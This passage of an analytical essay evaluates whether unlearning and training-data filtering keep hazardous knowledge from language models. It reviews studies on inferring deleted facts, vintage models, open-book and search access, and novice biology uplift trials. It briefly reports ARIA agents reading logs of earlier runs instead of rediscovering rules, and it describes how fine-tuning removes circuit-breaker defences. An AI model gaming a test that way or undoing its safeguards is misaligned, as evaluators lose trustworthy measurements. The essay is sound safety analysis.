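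Even a recall of 0.8 is not success, because removing only part of a minimal set by definition leaves the target deducible, unless the method happens to have destroyed another fact that the remaining deduction needs. However, Wu and colleagues applied the rules themselves instead of asking the models to make the deductions, so their results describe what a perfect reasoner could recover. The models they tested may be able to recover much less.

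In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025; not the group that tested Evo 2) used real facts from an encyclopaedic database instead of invented families. For each of 200 target facts, they collected related facts that the unlearned model still believed, along routes of up to three steps. A stronger language model then rated from 0 to 5 how well these facts supported the target. Counting the related facts lowered the measured effectiveness of unlearning by at least 20% in most settings, and by over 30% in more than half.

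A deletion's success is defined relative to a judge, so the same model can pass with one judge and fail with a stronger one. In a comparison on 50 targets, three PhD students overlooked routes in collections of 50 to 100 facts, and the AI judge sometimes skipped a step in a chain. A pass from either is therefore weak evidence that no route to the deleted fact exists.

Test results also depend on the kind of inference. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote questions that reach a deleted fact through six forms of reasoning, such as following a chain, eliminating alternatives or working backwards from a consequence that did not occur. One unlearning method reduced an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 63.5% on chain questions, but by only 27.6% on questions that required working backwards. A developer who had tested only chains would have overestimated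 how much the method had deleted, as in the family example with a missing rule.

*GONE* (Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong, 2026) provides some contrary evidence. Most methods it tested suppressed answers to direct questions better than answers to questions that needed two or three steps. But the paper's own method scored a perfect 1.000 for suppressing answers to the multi-step questions, and the model's score on unrelated facts about the same subjects fell only from 0.728 to 0.698. A developer can therefore stop a given model from answering such questions with little loss of other knowledge about the same subjects. However, the test relied on the unlearned model to do the reasoning, so the remaining facts may still imply the answer. The same method scored only 0.725 on questions that reversed the deleted relation.

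Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, tried to remove the supporting facts too. They tested their method on knowledge of the Harry Potter books in two much larger models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B. A model that has forgotten that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings can still infer it if it knows they have the same parents. The method searches the model for inference routes like this, then selects facts to delete so that every route it found is blocked, preferring facts the model holds less confidently. The table shows the results for Gemma with one common unlearning technique.

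| Facts deleted | Weakening of the supporting routes (1 = complete) | Share of neighbouring answers unchanged | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Targets only | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| Targets and all supporting facts found | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Targets and selected supporting facts | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.70 |

Deleting everything that supported the targets broke all the routes and ruined the model. The damage was milder in Qwen, where the same approach scored 0.96 on the routes and left 71% of neighbouring answers unchanged. Selective deletion was a better compromise, but it depends on finding the routes. The search found 1,376 valid routes in Gemma, while a reference map Wang and colleagues built from the books contained 2,794. In Qwen, the average score for selective deletion fell from 0.99 to 0.73 as the number of targets rose from 50 to 200, possibly because the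 search missed more of the routes to the additional targets. A hazardous subject could easily involve more than 200 facts, and there would be no reference map to show what the search had missed.

All of these tests measure a model just after deletion. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi, 2026) examines what happens when K grows afterwards. It uses knowledge-graph embeddings, which are simpler than language models. They represent each person or thing as a list of numbers and rank possible facts by plausibility. After deleting some facts, Fazel and colleagues continued training on other true facts, and the deleted ones rose in the rankings again. This happened to some extent even in a model retrained from scratch without the deleted facts, because it could infer them from the rest of the graph. The deleted facts recovered more in models that had undergone unlearning, because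 the new training also reversed part of the edit.

Fazel and colleagues contrast this with an earlier experiment in which a language model was retrained without certain facts about fictitious authors and regained none of them during harmless fine-tuning. Those facts were isolated, so the model had nothing to infer them from. So the risk of a fact returning seems to depend heavily on how closely it is connected to what the developer keeps.

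### Deductions that nobody can afford

The closure describes real models poorly because it ignores how much computation a deduction takes. The rules of chess determine whether the King's Gambit wins, draws or loses against perfect play, so the answer is in the closure of those rules. But a model can know the rules without knowing the answer, since finding it by searching all possible games would take an impractical amount of computation.

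A more realistic version limits the number of steps. Let Ω(K, R, d) be what someone can derive from K in at most d rounds of applying the rules:

Ω(K, R, 0) = K

Ω(K, R, d + 1) = Ω(K, R, d) plus every fact that one use of a rule in R produces from it

Ω(K, R, d) is also monotonic, and it grows as d increases. Premise 3 then becomes the claim that the missing fact is outside Ω(K, R, d) for any depth d that the model and its user can manage. The tests by Wei and colleagues and by Dahal and colleagues go no further than three steps, so a model that passes either one might still derive the missing fact through a longer chain.

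Better judgment can put a fact many steps away within reach without any increase in computing power. Suppose, for illustration, that a reasoner has 50 possible moves at each step. A blind search has to check 125,000 chains to cover three steps and about 16 billion to cover six. A reasoner that can pick out the five most promising moves at each step needs to check only about 16,000 six-step chains, provided the right move is always among the five.

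Publishing an intermediate result can also shorten the route to a hazardous fact. The full closure stays the same, because it already contained the result, but a fact that was six steps away may now be only two away. A developer who checks new papers only for the hazardous fact itself would miss this.

### Measurements and guesses

Greater depth doesn't help if no rule leads to the fact. In the invented world of Wu and colleagues, the 48 rules produce only family relationships, so nobody can deduce from them that the character Sloane Lee was a banker. Many facts that somebody has to measure can't be deduced either. In an example from Bogen and colleagues, a model that proposes new drugs cannot establish by itself that they are safe for people. Premise 3 can hold indefinitely for facts like these if deduction is the only way to recover them.

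A model may still be able to guess a deleted fact that it can't deduce. None of the 48 rules yields a birthplace, but Wu and colleagues usually gave a child the same birthplace as a parent when they generated their families. A model that knows where the parent was born therefore has a good chance of guessing the child's birthplace.

Much real inference reaches conclusions that are likely but not certain. Wei and colleagues describe a model from which the identity of the architects of Brookfield Place, a building in Toronto, had apparently been deleted. The model retained the claims that the firm B+H Architects was known for its connection with a property company and that this company owned the building. The AI judge inferred the deleted fact from these two claims, which was a good guess but not a deduction. The conclusion in the family example is no more certain, since Wyatt could be Xavier's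 son from an earlier marriage. As printed, two of Wu and colleagues' rules for identifying someone's child would also count a son-in-law or daughter-in-law.

A chain of guesses is less reliable than each guess in it. If each of four steps has an independent 80% chance of being right, the chain has a 41% chance. Several separate routes to the same answer can make up for this. Wei and colleagues found that even facts the model held with low confidence helped the judge.

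Monotonicity also no longer strictly holds when inferences are uncertain. If the model learns that Xavier had an earlier wife, it should become less sure that Camila is Wyatt's mother, even though K has grown. More information usually improves guesses overall, but it can make a particular guess worse. We can therefore prove that the gap never widens under strict deduction, but with guesswork it only tends to narrow.

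How useful a guess is depends on whether the user can check it. Someone who can easily try ten candidates only needs one of them to be right. Bogen and colleagues note that a model can produce a particular phone number even if its developer removed every example of that number from the training data. But the user has learned nothing unless something singles that number out from millions of others. Where checking requires difficult laboratory work, an uncertain inference leaves much of the original obstacle in place.

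The case against premise 3 is therefore strongest for facts that follow in a few reliable steps from material the developer has to keep. Deleting such a fact gives little protection against a capable reasoner, and deleting the material it follows from damages permitted uses. For more distant facts, the premise may be true for years, but one valid derivation from true, available facts would permanently refute it. A failed attempt shows only that the reasoners of the time could not derive the fact from the literature they had.

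## Can models recover findings they were never shown?

To test premise 3, researchers need a fact that they know but that is missing from the model's training data. This is hard because language models are trained on a large part of the internet, so a correct answer may come from memory. Researchers have avoided this problem by inventing facts, by using papers published after the model's training data was collected, and by training models only on old text. They can also give a model a problem that nobody has solved.

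### The unnamed city

In an early experiment, *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) tested whether a model could piece together a censored fact from hints scattered across its training documents. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on statements of distance, such as that "City 50337" is 16,900 km from Sydney. No document named the city. They then asked the model which city this was, what country it was in and what people ate there, and it could identify the city as Paris. The model answered without the distances in its input and without writing out any reasoning, so it had probably worked out the answer during training.

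Three accurate distances are usually enough to locate a point on the globe, so the city's identity could be deduced from the training data and ordinary geography. The training data included far more than that, with about 5,000 statements for each of five hidden cities. But Treutlein and colleagues made the task harder by adding random errors to the distances and using only known cities at least 2,000 km away.

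In other tasks, models inferred how biased a coin was from the results of individual flips, and stated the rule of a mathematical function after seeing only pairs of inputs and outputs. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task where the researchers compared them. But the ability was unreliable. GPT-3.5 never learned some of the functions, and smaller models had particular trouble with complex structures.

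The inference is a problem for a safety case because it happens during training. A filter usually examines one document at a time, and here no single document revealed the missing information. So premise 2 could fail even if the filter worked perfectly.

Still, the experiment falls far short of showing that a model could recover a dangerous capability. The model had already learned where Paris is and what Parisians eat, and lacked only the link between the city and an arbitrary label. A developer who filters out a whole subject removes much more than that. Hints in real training data are also unlikely to include thousands of similar statements about one hidden fact.

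The models also had to answer without thinking aloud. GPT-3.5 did worse when Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 of the statements in its input instead of fine-tuning it on them, and it essentially failed the city task. They did not let it reason about the statements before answering, which current models routinely do.

### From a reference list to an idea

Chen, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstruction*, tested whether seven such models could work out what a published paper had proposed from the earlier works it cited. (They are not the Anthropic group that filtered weapons data.) The 643 papers came from the talks at a machine learning conference and from five Nature journals, and more than three quarters of them first appeared in 2026. For each paper, the model saw the titles and abstracts of the cited works but nothing from the paper's own publication date or later, and it could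 not search the web. It then had to write five different hypotheses, each with a title and a short summary.

A second language model then compared each hypothesis with the paper's real title and abstract and decided whether the two described the same core idea. The hypothesis had to address the same question and make essentially the same claim, not just share a topic.

match rate = hypotheses judged to match ÷ all hypotheses

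Chen and colleagues averaged this rate over papers and judges, and no model judged its own hypotheses. Between 3.4% and 15.0% of hypotheses matched, depending on the model and field.

They then combined the four best models. Each model wrote five hypotheses, criticised the others' hypotheses, and could revise its own in response to criticism. The models then voted in a tournament that reduced the twenty candidates to five. When voting, they saw the references but not the paper. With this pipeline, 22.9% to 41.6% of the hypotheses matched.

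| Field | Papers | Hypotheses that matched, best single model | Hypotheses that matched, pipeline | Papers with at least one match, best single model | Papers with at least one match, pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 120 | 9.3% | 22.9% | 38.9% | 40.1% |
| Astronomy | 85 | 15.5% | 36.5% | 56.9% | 58.9% |
| Chemistry | 105 | 16.8% | 38.4% | 60.6% | 59.0% |
| Materials | 117 | 15.4% | 40.1% | 54.4% | 63.3% |
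| Medicine | 78 | 15.8% | 41.6% | 66.2% | 65.0% |
| Physics | 138 | 15.8% | 36.4% | 58.0% | 59.4% |
| All | 643 | 14.6% | 35.6% | 55.1% | 57.1% |

The single-model figures in the table are slightly higher than the range above because only the other three top models acted as judges.

The last two columns matter more for premise 3 than the headline rates. A single model had at least one match among its five hypotheses for 55% of the papers, and the pipeline raised this only to 57%. (The pipeline's figure is probably a little low, since each judge skipped the hypotheses that came from its own model.) So the pipeline found matches for hardly any papers that a single model missed. It mainly replaced wrong guesses with right ones. That would raise the chance of picking a match from about 15% to 36% for someone who can follow up only one guess, but would add little for someone who can easily check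 all five.

That improvement is a sign of better judgment, which the previous section described as a way to make long chains of inference practical. A random pick from the twenty original hypotheses would have matched 12.6% of the time, so the models could tell to some extent which ideas were promising without seeing the answer. Part of the gain may come from length. The pipeline's hypotheses averaged 114 words and the single models' averaged 56, and a longer summary has more chances to mention the right idea.

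All of these figures depend on model judges, which Chen and colleagues have not yet compared with human experts. The judges also didn't agree closely with one another. Claude and GPT consistently rated the pipeline's hypotheses more generously than Kimi and GLM did, and outside machine learning the standard deviation between judges was 8 to 11 percentage points.

The models may also have read some of the papers during training, so Chen and colleagues looked separately at the 236 papers that first appeared after 22 March 2026, the latest training cutoff among the seven models. The pipeline matched 19.7% to 41.6% of the time on these, averaging 31.1% across the fields, and the best single model averaged 12.4%. Both did somewhat worse than on the full set, which could be because the models remembered some of the older papers or because the mix of papers was different. Chen and colleagues also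 only estimated the cutoff, by subtracting 116 days from the release date of Kimi K3. Even so, memory seems unlikely to explain most of the matches.

### An idea is less than a result

One of the matches shows how much can still be missing. The paper in question measured how much language models memorise. Its authors trained models on random strings, which contain no pattern to learn, and found that a model can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. Kimi K3 proposed the same experiment for the same reason, and the judges unanimously accepted the match. But its hypothesis did not contain the number, which somebody had to measure. (The paper had also been public since May 2025, about ten months before Kimi K3's estimated cutoff, so this particular match may have been a memory.)

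A judge also doesn't check whether an idea would work. Most published papers report something that succeeded, so a hypothesis that matches one is probably better than average, but the model's user has no list of published papers to compare it with. On a hazardous subject, the user would have five plausible proposals and wouldn't know which was right.

The reference lists also made the task easier. Researchers finish choosing their references after they have had the idea, so a list shows a good deal about which findings to combine. Someone using a filtered model would first have to find the relevant works among millions of others without knowing quite what to look for, a step that *Reconstruction* does not measure.

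In another respect, the test was too strict. One physics paper tracked how a cloud of magnons, magnetic waves that behave like particles, settles into a common rhythm. Claude Opus 4.8 suggested letting two such clouds overlap and looking for interference. The judges unanimously rejected this because it was a different idea, but it may still be a good experiment. Premise 3 fails if the model finds any workable route to the harmful result, including one that nobody has published.

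### Models that stop in 1930

A vintage model can be tested on many more findings, since everything after its cutoff date should be new to it. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026, *Introducing talkie*) trained a model with 13 billion parameters on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They also trained a "modern twin", with the same design and amount of computation, on text from today's web.

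Levine and colleagues also tested Talkie on computer programming, though it had read nothing about digital computers. They gave it a few short Python programs as examples and allowed it 100 attempts at each new problem. It solved some, but every correct solution was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the most interesting success, Talkie was given a program that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and it wrote the decoding program by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Larger vintage models did slightly better at such problems, but they remained far behind their modern twins.

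Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900 and tried to get it to produce quantum mechanics and relativity, according to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article about a feature in Nature. Hla told the model about the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal in a way that the wave theory of light could not explain. The model once answered that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta that Einstein published in 1905. Most of its other answers failed and imitated the style of old physics books. *GPT-1905* (mhla) describes a companion model with 3.29 billion parameters and a slightly later cutoff, so its training text includes Planck's early work but not special relativity or the photon.

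Hla also supplied the thought experiment of a person in a lift, which helped Einstein towards general relativity. Like the reference lists in *Reconstruction*, this was a hint from someone who already knew the answer. Success with such help would show that a model can complete an inference once pointed in the right direction, but it would be weaker evidence that the model could have found that direction alone.

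These failures are weak evidence about the most capable current models. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) still described talkie as one of the largest vintage models in September 2026, but it is weak by modern standards. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tested it in *A Language Model from 1913*. It scored 49.8% on HellaSwag, a set of questions about everyday situations, while GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with about an eighth as many parameters, scored 48.8%. On easy school science questions, talkie scored 55.8%, compared with 77.4% for a modern model with only 4 billion parameters.

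Poor text quality explains some of this weakness. The software that transcribes old books and newspapers from paper makes many mistakes. In controlled experiments by Levine and colleagues, models trained on such transcriptions reached only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions with the same amount of computation. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%.

A vintage model also lacks much more than a filtered model does. Talkie is missing nearly a century of science, including most of the concepts used to express modern findings. A model with one hazardous subject filtered out still has the neighbouring subjects, modern vocabulary and general methods. It probably needs fewer steps to reach the missing facts, so tests on vintage models are likely to underestimate what a filtered model of the same ability could work out.

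### How the future leaked in

Vintage models also make filter failures unusually easy to spot, because anyone can recognise a fact from the wrong decade. Talkie's developers used a classifier to find and remove documents containing anachronistic phrases. Levine and colleagues report that an earlier 7-billion-parameter version could still identify Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and name several of his laws. The 13-billion-parameter version could also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

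Such a filter can miss modern documents catalogued under the wrong date, as well as later introductions or footnotes in old books. Levine and colleagues also avoided transcribing their sources with modern AI models, which are more accurate than older software but sometimes insert modern facts into the text.

Luo and colleagues found that their own vintage model, which has 7.24 billion parameters and a cutoff of 1913, had learned about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced both to series of publications that the library catalogue dated by their first year. If a journal began in 1890, for example, every later volume could pass the filter. A developer who uses catalogue entries to filter out a hazardous subject could easily make the same mistake, and would have no date in the text to reveal it.

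They also tried to measure leakage by asking models about 1,744 historical events. To pass the strict test, a model had to give the right year and a true fact that was not in the question. The conversational version of talkie passed on 34.5% of the events before its cutoff and 0.0% of the 1,025 events after it. Under a looser standard that ignored the year, it passed on 53.3% and 0.9%.

So talkie showed almost no leaked knowledge on this test, although its developers had already seen it discuss the United Nations. A model that fails to recall two thirds of the events it should know will also fail to recall most of what leaked. Similarly, a low score on an exam in hazardous knowledge is good evidence for premise 2 only if the model does well on comparable subjects that the developer did not remove.

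*Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a test that does not depend on recall. The model in question learned from classical Chinese text with a cutoff of 1840. Its developers gave it chronicles that historians compiled after that date, covering events on both sides of it year by year, and measured how improbable the model found the text for each year:

surprise ratio = vintage model's surprise at a passage ÷ modern model's surprise at the same passage

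Dividing by the modern model's surprise corrects for passages written in a more difficult style. If the cutoff works, the ratio should be higher for the years after 1840 than for the years before. A developer could compare a filtered model with an unfiltered one in a similar way, without needing either to answer questions.

Researchers can also rule out memory by inventing the laws of nature that a model has to discover. ARIA (2026), a British research funding agency, built simulated worlds with such laws and had AI agents investigate them with virtual instruments. But in early runs, some agents could see the logs of previous attempts and tried to read those instead of rediscovering the rules. ARIA concluded that capable agents will use any source of information they can reach. A clean test of premise 3 therefore has to block every other source, so its results are a poor guide to what a model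 will do when those sources are available.

### Could a model from 1911 find general relativity?

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, made the best-known proposal for such a test. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he suggested training a model only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He meant this as a test for artificial general intelligence. Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026), in *The Einstein Test*, likewise propose assessing AI by whether it can independently rediscover known breakthroughs.

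Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in *LLMs can't jump* that language models would fail. Zahavy distinguishes three kinds of inference. Deduction applies a rule to a case, induction draws a rule from many cases, and abduction invents a new explanation for something puzzling, often from very little data. Einstein had too few observations to reach general relativity by induction, and he could not deduce its axioms because deduction has to start from them. Zahavy accepts that a language model given those axioms could plausibly do the rest, but argues that it has no mechanism for inventing them.

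Some experimental evidence supports this. 张 reports a test in which the MIT computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues gave an AI model specialised in orbits simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model learned something useful but never found the law. Instead, it produced a different, incorrect law of gravity for each system.

Even if Zahavy is right, the conclusion applies to only a narrow class of missing knowledge. A developer who filters out a hazardous subject mostly removes applied knowledge, such as which known technique works on which known problem. Some of that knowledge must have taken a leap of imagination to discover, but much of it probably came from trial and error or from combining existing methods, and models can already combine methods. A model that could never have discovered general relativity may still be able to recover that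 kind of knowledge.

Nobody can yet run the 1911 test on a model that reasons as well as the best current ones. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original 2022 ChatGPT. A 1911 cutoff would leave less text than their 1930 cutoff. If such a model failed the test, we would learn very little, but if it succeeded without leaks or hints, that would be strong evidence against premise 3.

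Modern models can attempt the same discoveries if researchers disguise them. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues reword landmark findings as puzzles without the technical terms. This makes the answer harder to recite, but it may still be in the weights, and a good enough model could recognise the reworded problem.

### Problems that nobody had solved

Open problems in mathematics avoid this difficulty. If no human has found the answer, no training document contains it.

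By July 2026 researchers had used Anthropic's model Fable to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra about polynomial maps. A polynomial map uses polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another, and its Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches or squeezes space at each point. The conjecture held that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. The counterexample showed that this is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would have been very unlikely to find it.

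Two months earlier, an AI system had disproved Paul Erdős's 80-year-old conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Mullainathan called this real conceptual progress, according to 张, because the system introduced some small new abstractions. Mullainathan thought it had still worked by combining ideas from the mathematical literature. In the same month, Castelvecchi (2026) wrote in the Nature article *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* that AI systems were mostly reusing techniques they had absorbed from existing work.

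People often make that observation to play down what AI has achieved. It doesn't help a safety argument, because premise 3 is supposed to rule out this kind of recombination.

But we can't infer from these results how often a model can make such a derivation. A company can try its models on hundreds of open problems and announce the ones they solve, whereas someone trying to fill a gap in a filtered model's knowledge needs one particular fact. The models that solved mathematical problems also had the full literature of their field, while a filtered model lacks at least part of the relevant literature.

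Mathematics is also a favourable case because answers are easy to check. To confirm a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, one only has to calculate the map's Jacobian determinant and find two inputs with the same output, which shows that the map has no inverse. A computer can do both in moments. Proofs take more work, but a program can check them too if somebody writes them in a suitable formal language.

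Cheap checks make up for unreliable guesses. If each attempt has an independent probability p of being right, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of finding the answer. With 5,000 attempts and an automatic check on each, the chance of finding it is over 99%. With the same model, a laboratory that can test only 20 candidates has about a 2% chance. Real attempts are not independent, since a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so the first figure is too high. Developers can also use automatic checks in training by rewarding a model whenever its answer passes.

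In *AI labs need to start funding historical research*, the historian Breen (2026) found the same pattern outside mathematics. In Breen's experience, the latest models do best on problems that experts have already identified, where the data is digitally available and, most importantly, where a proposed solution can be clearly proved or disproved.

Laboratory science often doesn't meet the last of these conditions. An experiment takes materials, equipment and perhaps weeks of work, and a negative result is hard to interpret because the idea may have been wrong or the person may have carried out the experiment badly, which is likely if the procedure depends on tacit knowledge. A failed calculation is rarely this ambiguous. So the mathematical results are strong evidence against premise 3 where a computer can check the answer, as it often can in software, and much weaker evidence where checking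 it takes a laboratory experiment. The difference may shrink, since some research groups are building systems in which an AI plans the experiments and robots carry them out.

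## What changes when the system can search and use tools?

Premise 4 of the knowledge-absence argument is that neither the model nor its user can readily get the missing knowledge elsewhere. This premise is hard to defend for a system with a search tool, because search tools are designed to supply missing knowledge.

Take the chess model whose developer removed everything about the King's Gambit, and suppose someone connects it to the web. A user asks how White should continue after Black takes the offered pawn. The system could then work like this:

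1. The model writes a search query. It doesn't know the opening's name, so it describes the moves.
2. The software around the model runs the search and returns a list of pages.
3. The model picks a page, and the software places the text in the model's input.
4. The model learns the opening's name from that page and searches again under "King's Gambit".
5. It answers from the pages it has gathered.

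Reading the pages doesn't change the model's weights. If the developer took the pages away and repeated the closed-book exam, the model would do as badly as before.

A closed-book exam can refute a claim that a system with search is safe, but it cannot support one. In the notation for deductive closure, K is what the model knows, R is the rules it can apply and d is the number of steps it can manage. The exam tests whether the answer is in Ω(K, R, d). A system with search also has the documents it can fetch, D, so the relevant set is Ω(K ∪ D, R, d), where K ∪ D means K and D together. This set contains all of the first one and may contain far more. So if a model can do the harmful task without documents, a system with search can do it too, but a model that fails without documents may succeed with them.

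Filtering still leaves the model a somewhat worse searcher, because it may not know the right terms or notice that a source is wrong. In the chess example, not knowing the terms stopped being a problem after one page. Failing to notice errors could remain a problem for longer, especially in a subject where much of the online material is unreliable.

### An open-book exam

O'Brien and colleagues tested how filtered models perform when given the missing information as input. They took the abstracts of 1,000 papers from the kind of biology their filter was meant to remove, and had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from them. The questions were meant to be ones that experts could answer without help and that other people would find hard alone but trivial with the abstract. They tested each model once without the abstracts and once with them.

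The filtered model scored close to random guessing without the abstracts, but did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when given them. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the small remaining gap may exist because a model does best when it can combine what it reads with what it already knows.

The exam was easier than real research in one way, because every question came with exactly the right document. O'Brien and colleagues compare this to using a perfect search engine that never returns anything misleading. The exam also tested only whether a model could find an answer in a short text, not whether it could combine twenty papers into a plan or notice that two of them disagree. A 6.9-billion-parameter model would probably do badly at those tasks with or without filtering, but much stronger models might not. So the result is good evidence that filtering does not stop a model from understanding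 a text on the removed subject, but weak evidence about what a system could do with a whole library.

Circuit breaking helped with this problem. It changes the trained model so that hazardous text no longer produces its usual internal activity, while harmless text still produces its own. This affects how the model processes text it is given, as well as what it recalls from training. O'Brien and colleagues found that models with both filtering and circuit breaking resisted answering correctly even when the abstract contained the answer.

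The two methods therefore complement each other, since filtering keeps the facts out of the weights and circuit breaking makes it harder to use facts from elsewhere. But the earlier fine-tuning tests showed that circuit breaking is easy to undo, and when O'Brien and colleagues combined fine-tuning with the open-book exam, all of their defences failed. An open-weight model's protection against supplied documents therefore lasts only until someone fine-tunes it away.

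### Could people just search for themselves?

The main objection to worrying about search is that if a document is public, people can find it without the model. What matters for safety is then the model's uplift, meaning how much better people do with it than they would have done anyway:

uplift ratio = success rate with the AI system ÷ success rate with the internet alone

A ratio of 1 means the system adds nothing. O'Brien and colleagues raised the objection in a 2025 footnote, saying they expected models with search tools to offer limited uplift.

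The objection changes the safety argument from "the system cannot do this" to "the system adds little". It also weakens the case for filtering, because most of the text that a filter removes from web data was already public. If people can easily find and use those documents, then an unfiltered model that has memorised them also adds little, and the developer had little reason to filter them out. Filtering public text makes sense only if a model gives people something that a search engine does not. A model might save them the search, or combine facts from hundreds of scattered pages and explain them. But a filtered model with a search tool can do at least some of this too.

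Kyle O'Brien, the paper's lead author, withdrew the footnote's argument in autumn 2026. He wrote that he had given too much weight to the chatbots of summer 2025, which did not obviously help someone who already had the relevant documents or a search tool. By then he was getting tremendous help from a group of Claude agents that ran his experiments around the clock, even though he already knew how to code. He now thinks the paper was too optimistic. He thinks aggressive filtering may work for a time, but "it won't hold up as model ...". A robust solution would prevent an open-weight model from learning the hazardous knowledge or reasoning about it when someone supplies it. He thinks this needs new science because scaling up known techniques will not be enough.

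O'Brien's own experience is a good counterexample to the footnote, because the agents save him a lot of labour even though he isn't missing any information. But he works entirely on a computer, where an agent can carry out a whole task and check the result. Someone who has to work with their hands may gain much less.

### What novices achieved with AI help

Two controlled studies from 2026 compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet, which is the comparison needed to address the objection. One took place at a computer and the other in a laboratory.

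Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave people with little or no experience of complex biology eight sets of difficult biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores available.

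The comparison with experts is less impressive than it sounds, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI. The study was also small, with ten people doing all the written and multiple-choice problems, alternating between working with and without AI, and another 47 doing the coding problems, usually one each. Still, even the lower end of the interval is well above 1. Participants could search the web whether or not they had AI, so the claim that people do about as well without AI is false for this sort of problem.

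The AI models often scored higher alone than the novices using them did. So the novices were not getting the most out of the models, and the measured uplift probably understates what a more skilled user would gain.

The laboratory study gave a very different result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading AI models of the time. Shortly before, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, explains that it was unclear whether a novice could turn such help into laboratory work.

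The participants worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that together model how a laboratory produces a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The researchers used versions of the AI models without the usual safety classifiers, so classifier refusals cannot explain the result.

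| Outcome | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 77 | 76 |
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells, one of the core tasks | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, although the second came close. Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the trial could not measure the effect on completion precisely. The uplift ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, which is compatible with AI greatly reducing people's chances of completion or more than doubling them. After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI raises the success rate on a typical task of this kind by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. When they broke the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion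 rate than the other group on 21 of them. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any AI model, which fits the idea that much of what they lacked was practical skill.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models, and suggests that lack of skill was only part of the problem. In one task, people first had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a collection, which they could do entirely at a computer. The original trial counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces, but many of them had also requested wrong ones and then used those in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people had made their last attempt with a combination of pieces and method that could have worked.

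Twelve people succeeded at this task, which is 21% of the original 56 but 41% of the 29, so the manual part may have been much easier than it looked. The 41% figure is probably somewhat high as an estimate for everyone, because people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants and cope better with badly written questions. This is a reason to expect more uplift from current models, but measuring it would take another trial.

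These mistakes matter for premise 4 because the participants had access to the DNA sequences and could have given them to the model. Models in 2025 often failed to work out the right answer from such material. A filter aimed at a narrow hazardous subject would probably not remove the ordinary biology that this step needs. So as models get better at using what a user gives them, a filtered model is likely to improve at such steps along with an unfiltered one.

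Neither study included a filtered model, so neither shows how much of the uplift would survive filtering. Let I be the success rate with the internet alone, F with a filtered model that can search, and U with an unfiltered model that can search. Then:

U ÷ I = (F ÷ I) × (U ÷ F)

The objection is that F ÷ I is close to 1. Zhang and colleagues measured something like U ÷ I and got about 4. F ÷ I could therefore be anywhere from 1, if all of that uplift came from facts in the models' memory, to about 4, if none of it did. The open-book exam suggests that U ÷ F is close to 1 when the right document is available, so a filtered model would keep most of the uplift in that case. But that exam used small models and easy questions, and settling the matter would require a study with all three groups.

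The objection already looks wrong for work at a computer, at least with unfiltered models. It was roughly right for laboratory work in summer 2025, though the uncertainty was wide, and it may no longer be right.

### Is filtering redundant?

A developer that runs its own model can watch what people do with it. Some critics therefore think filtering is unnecessary for such models.

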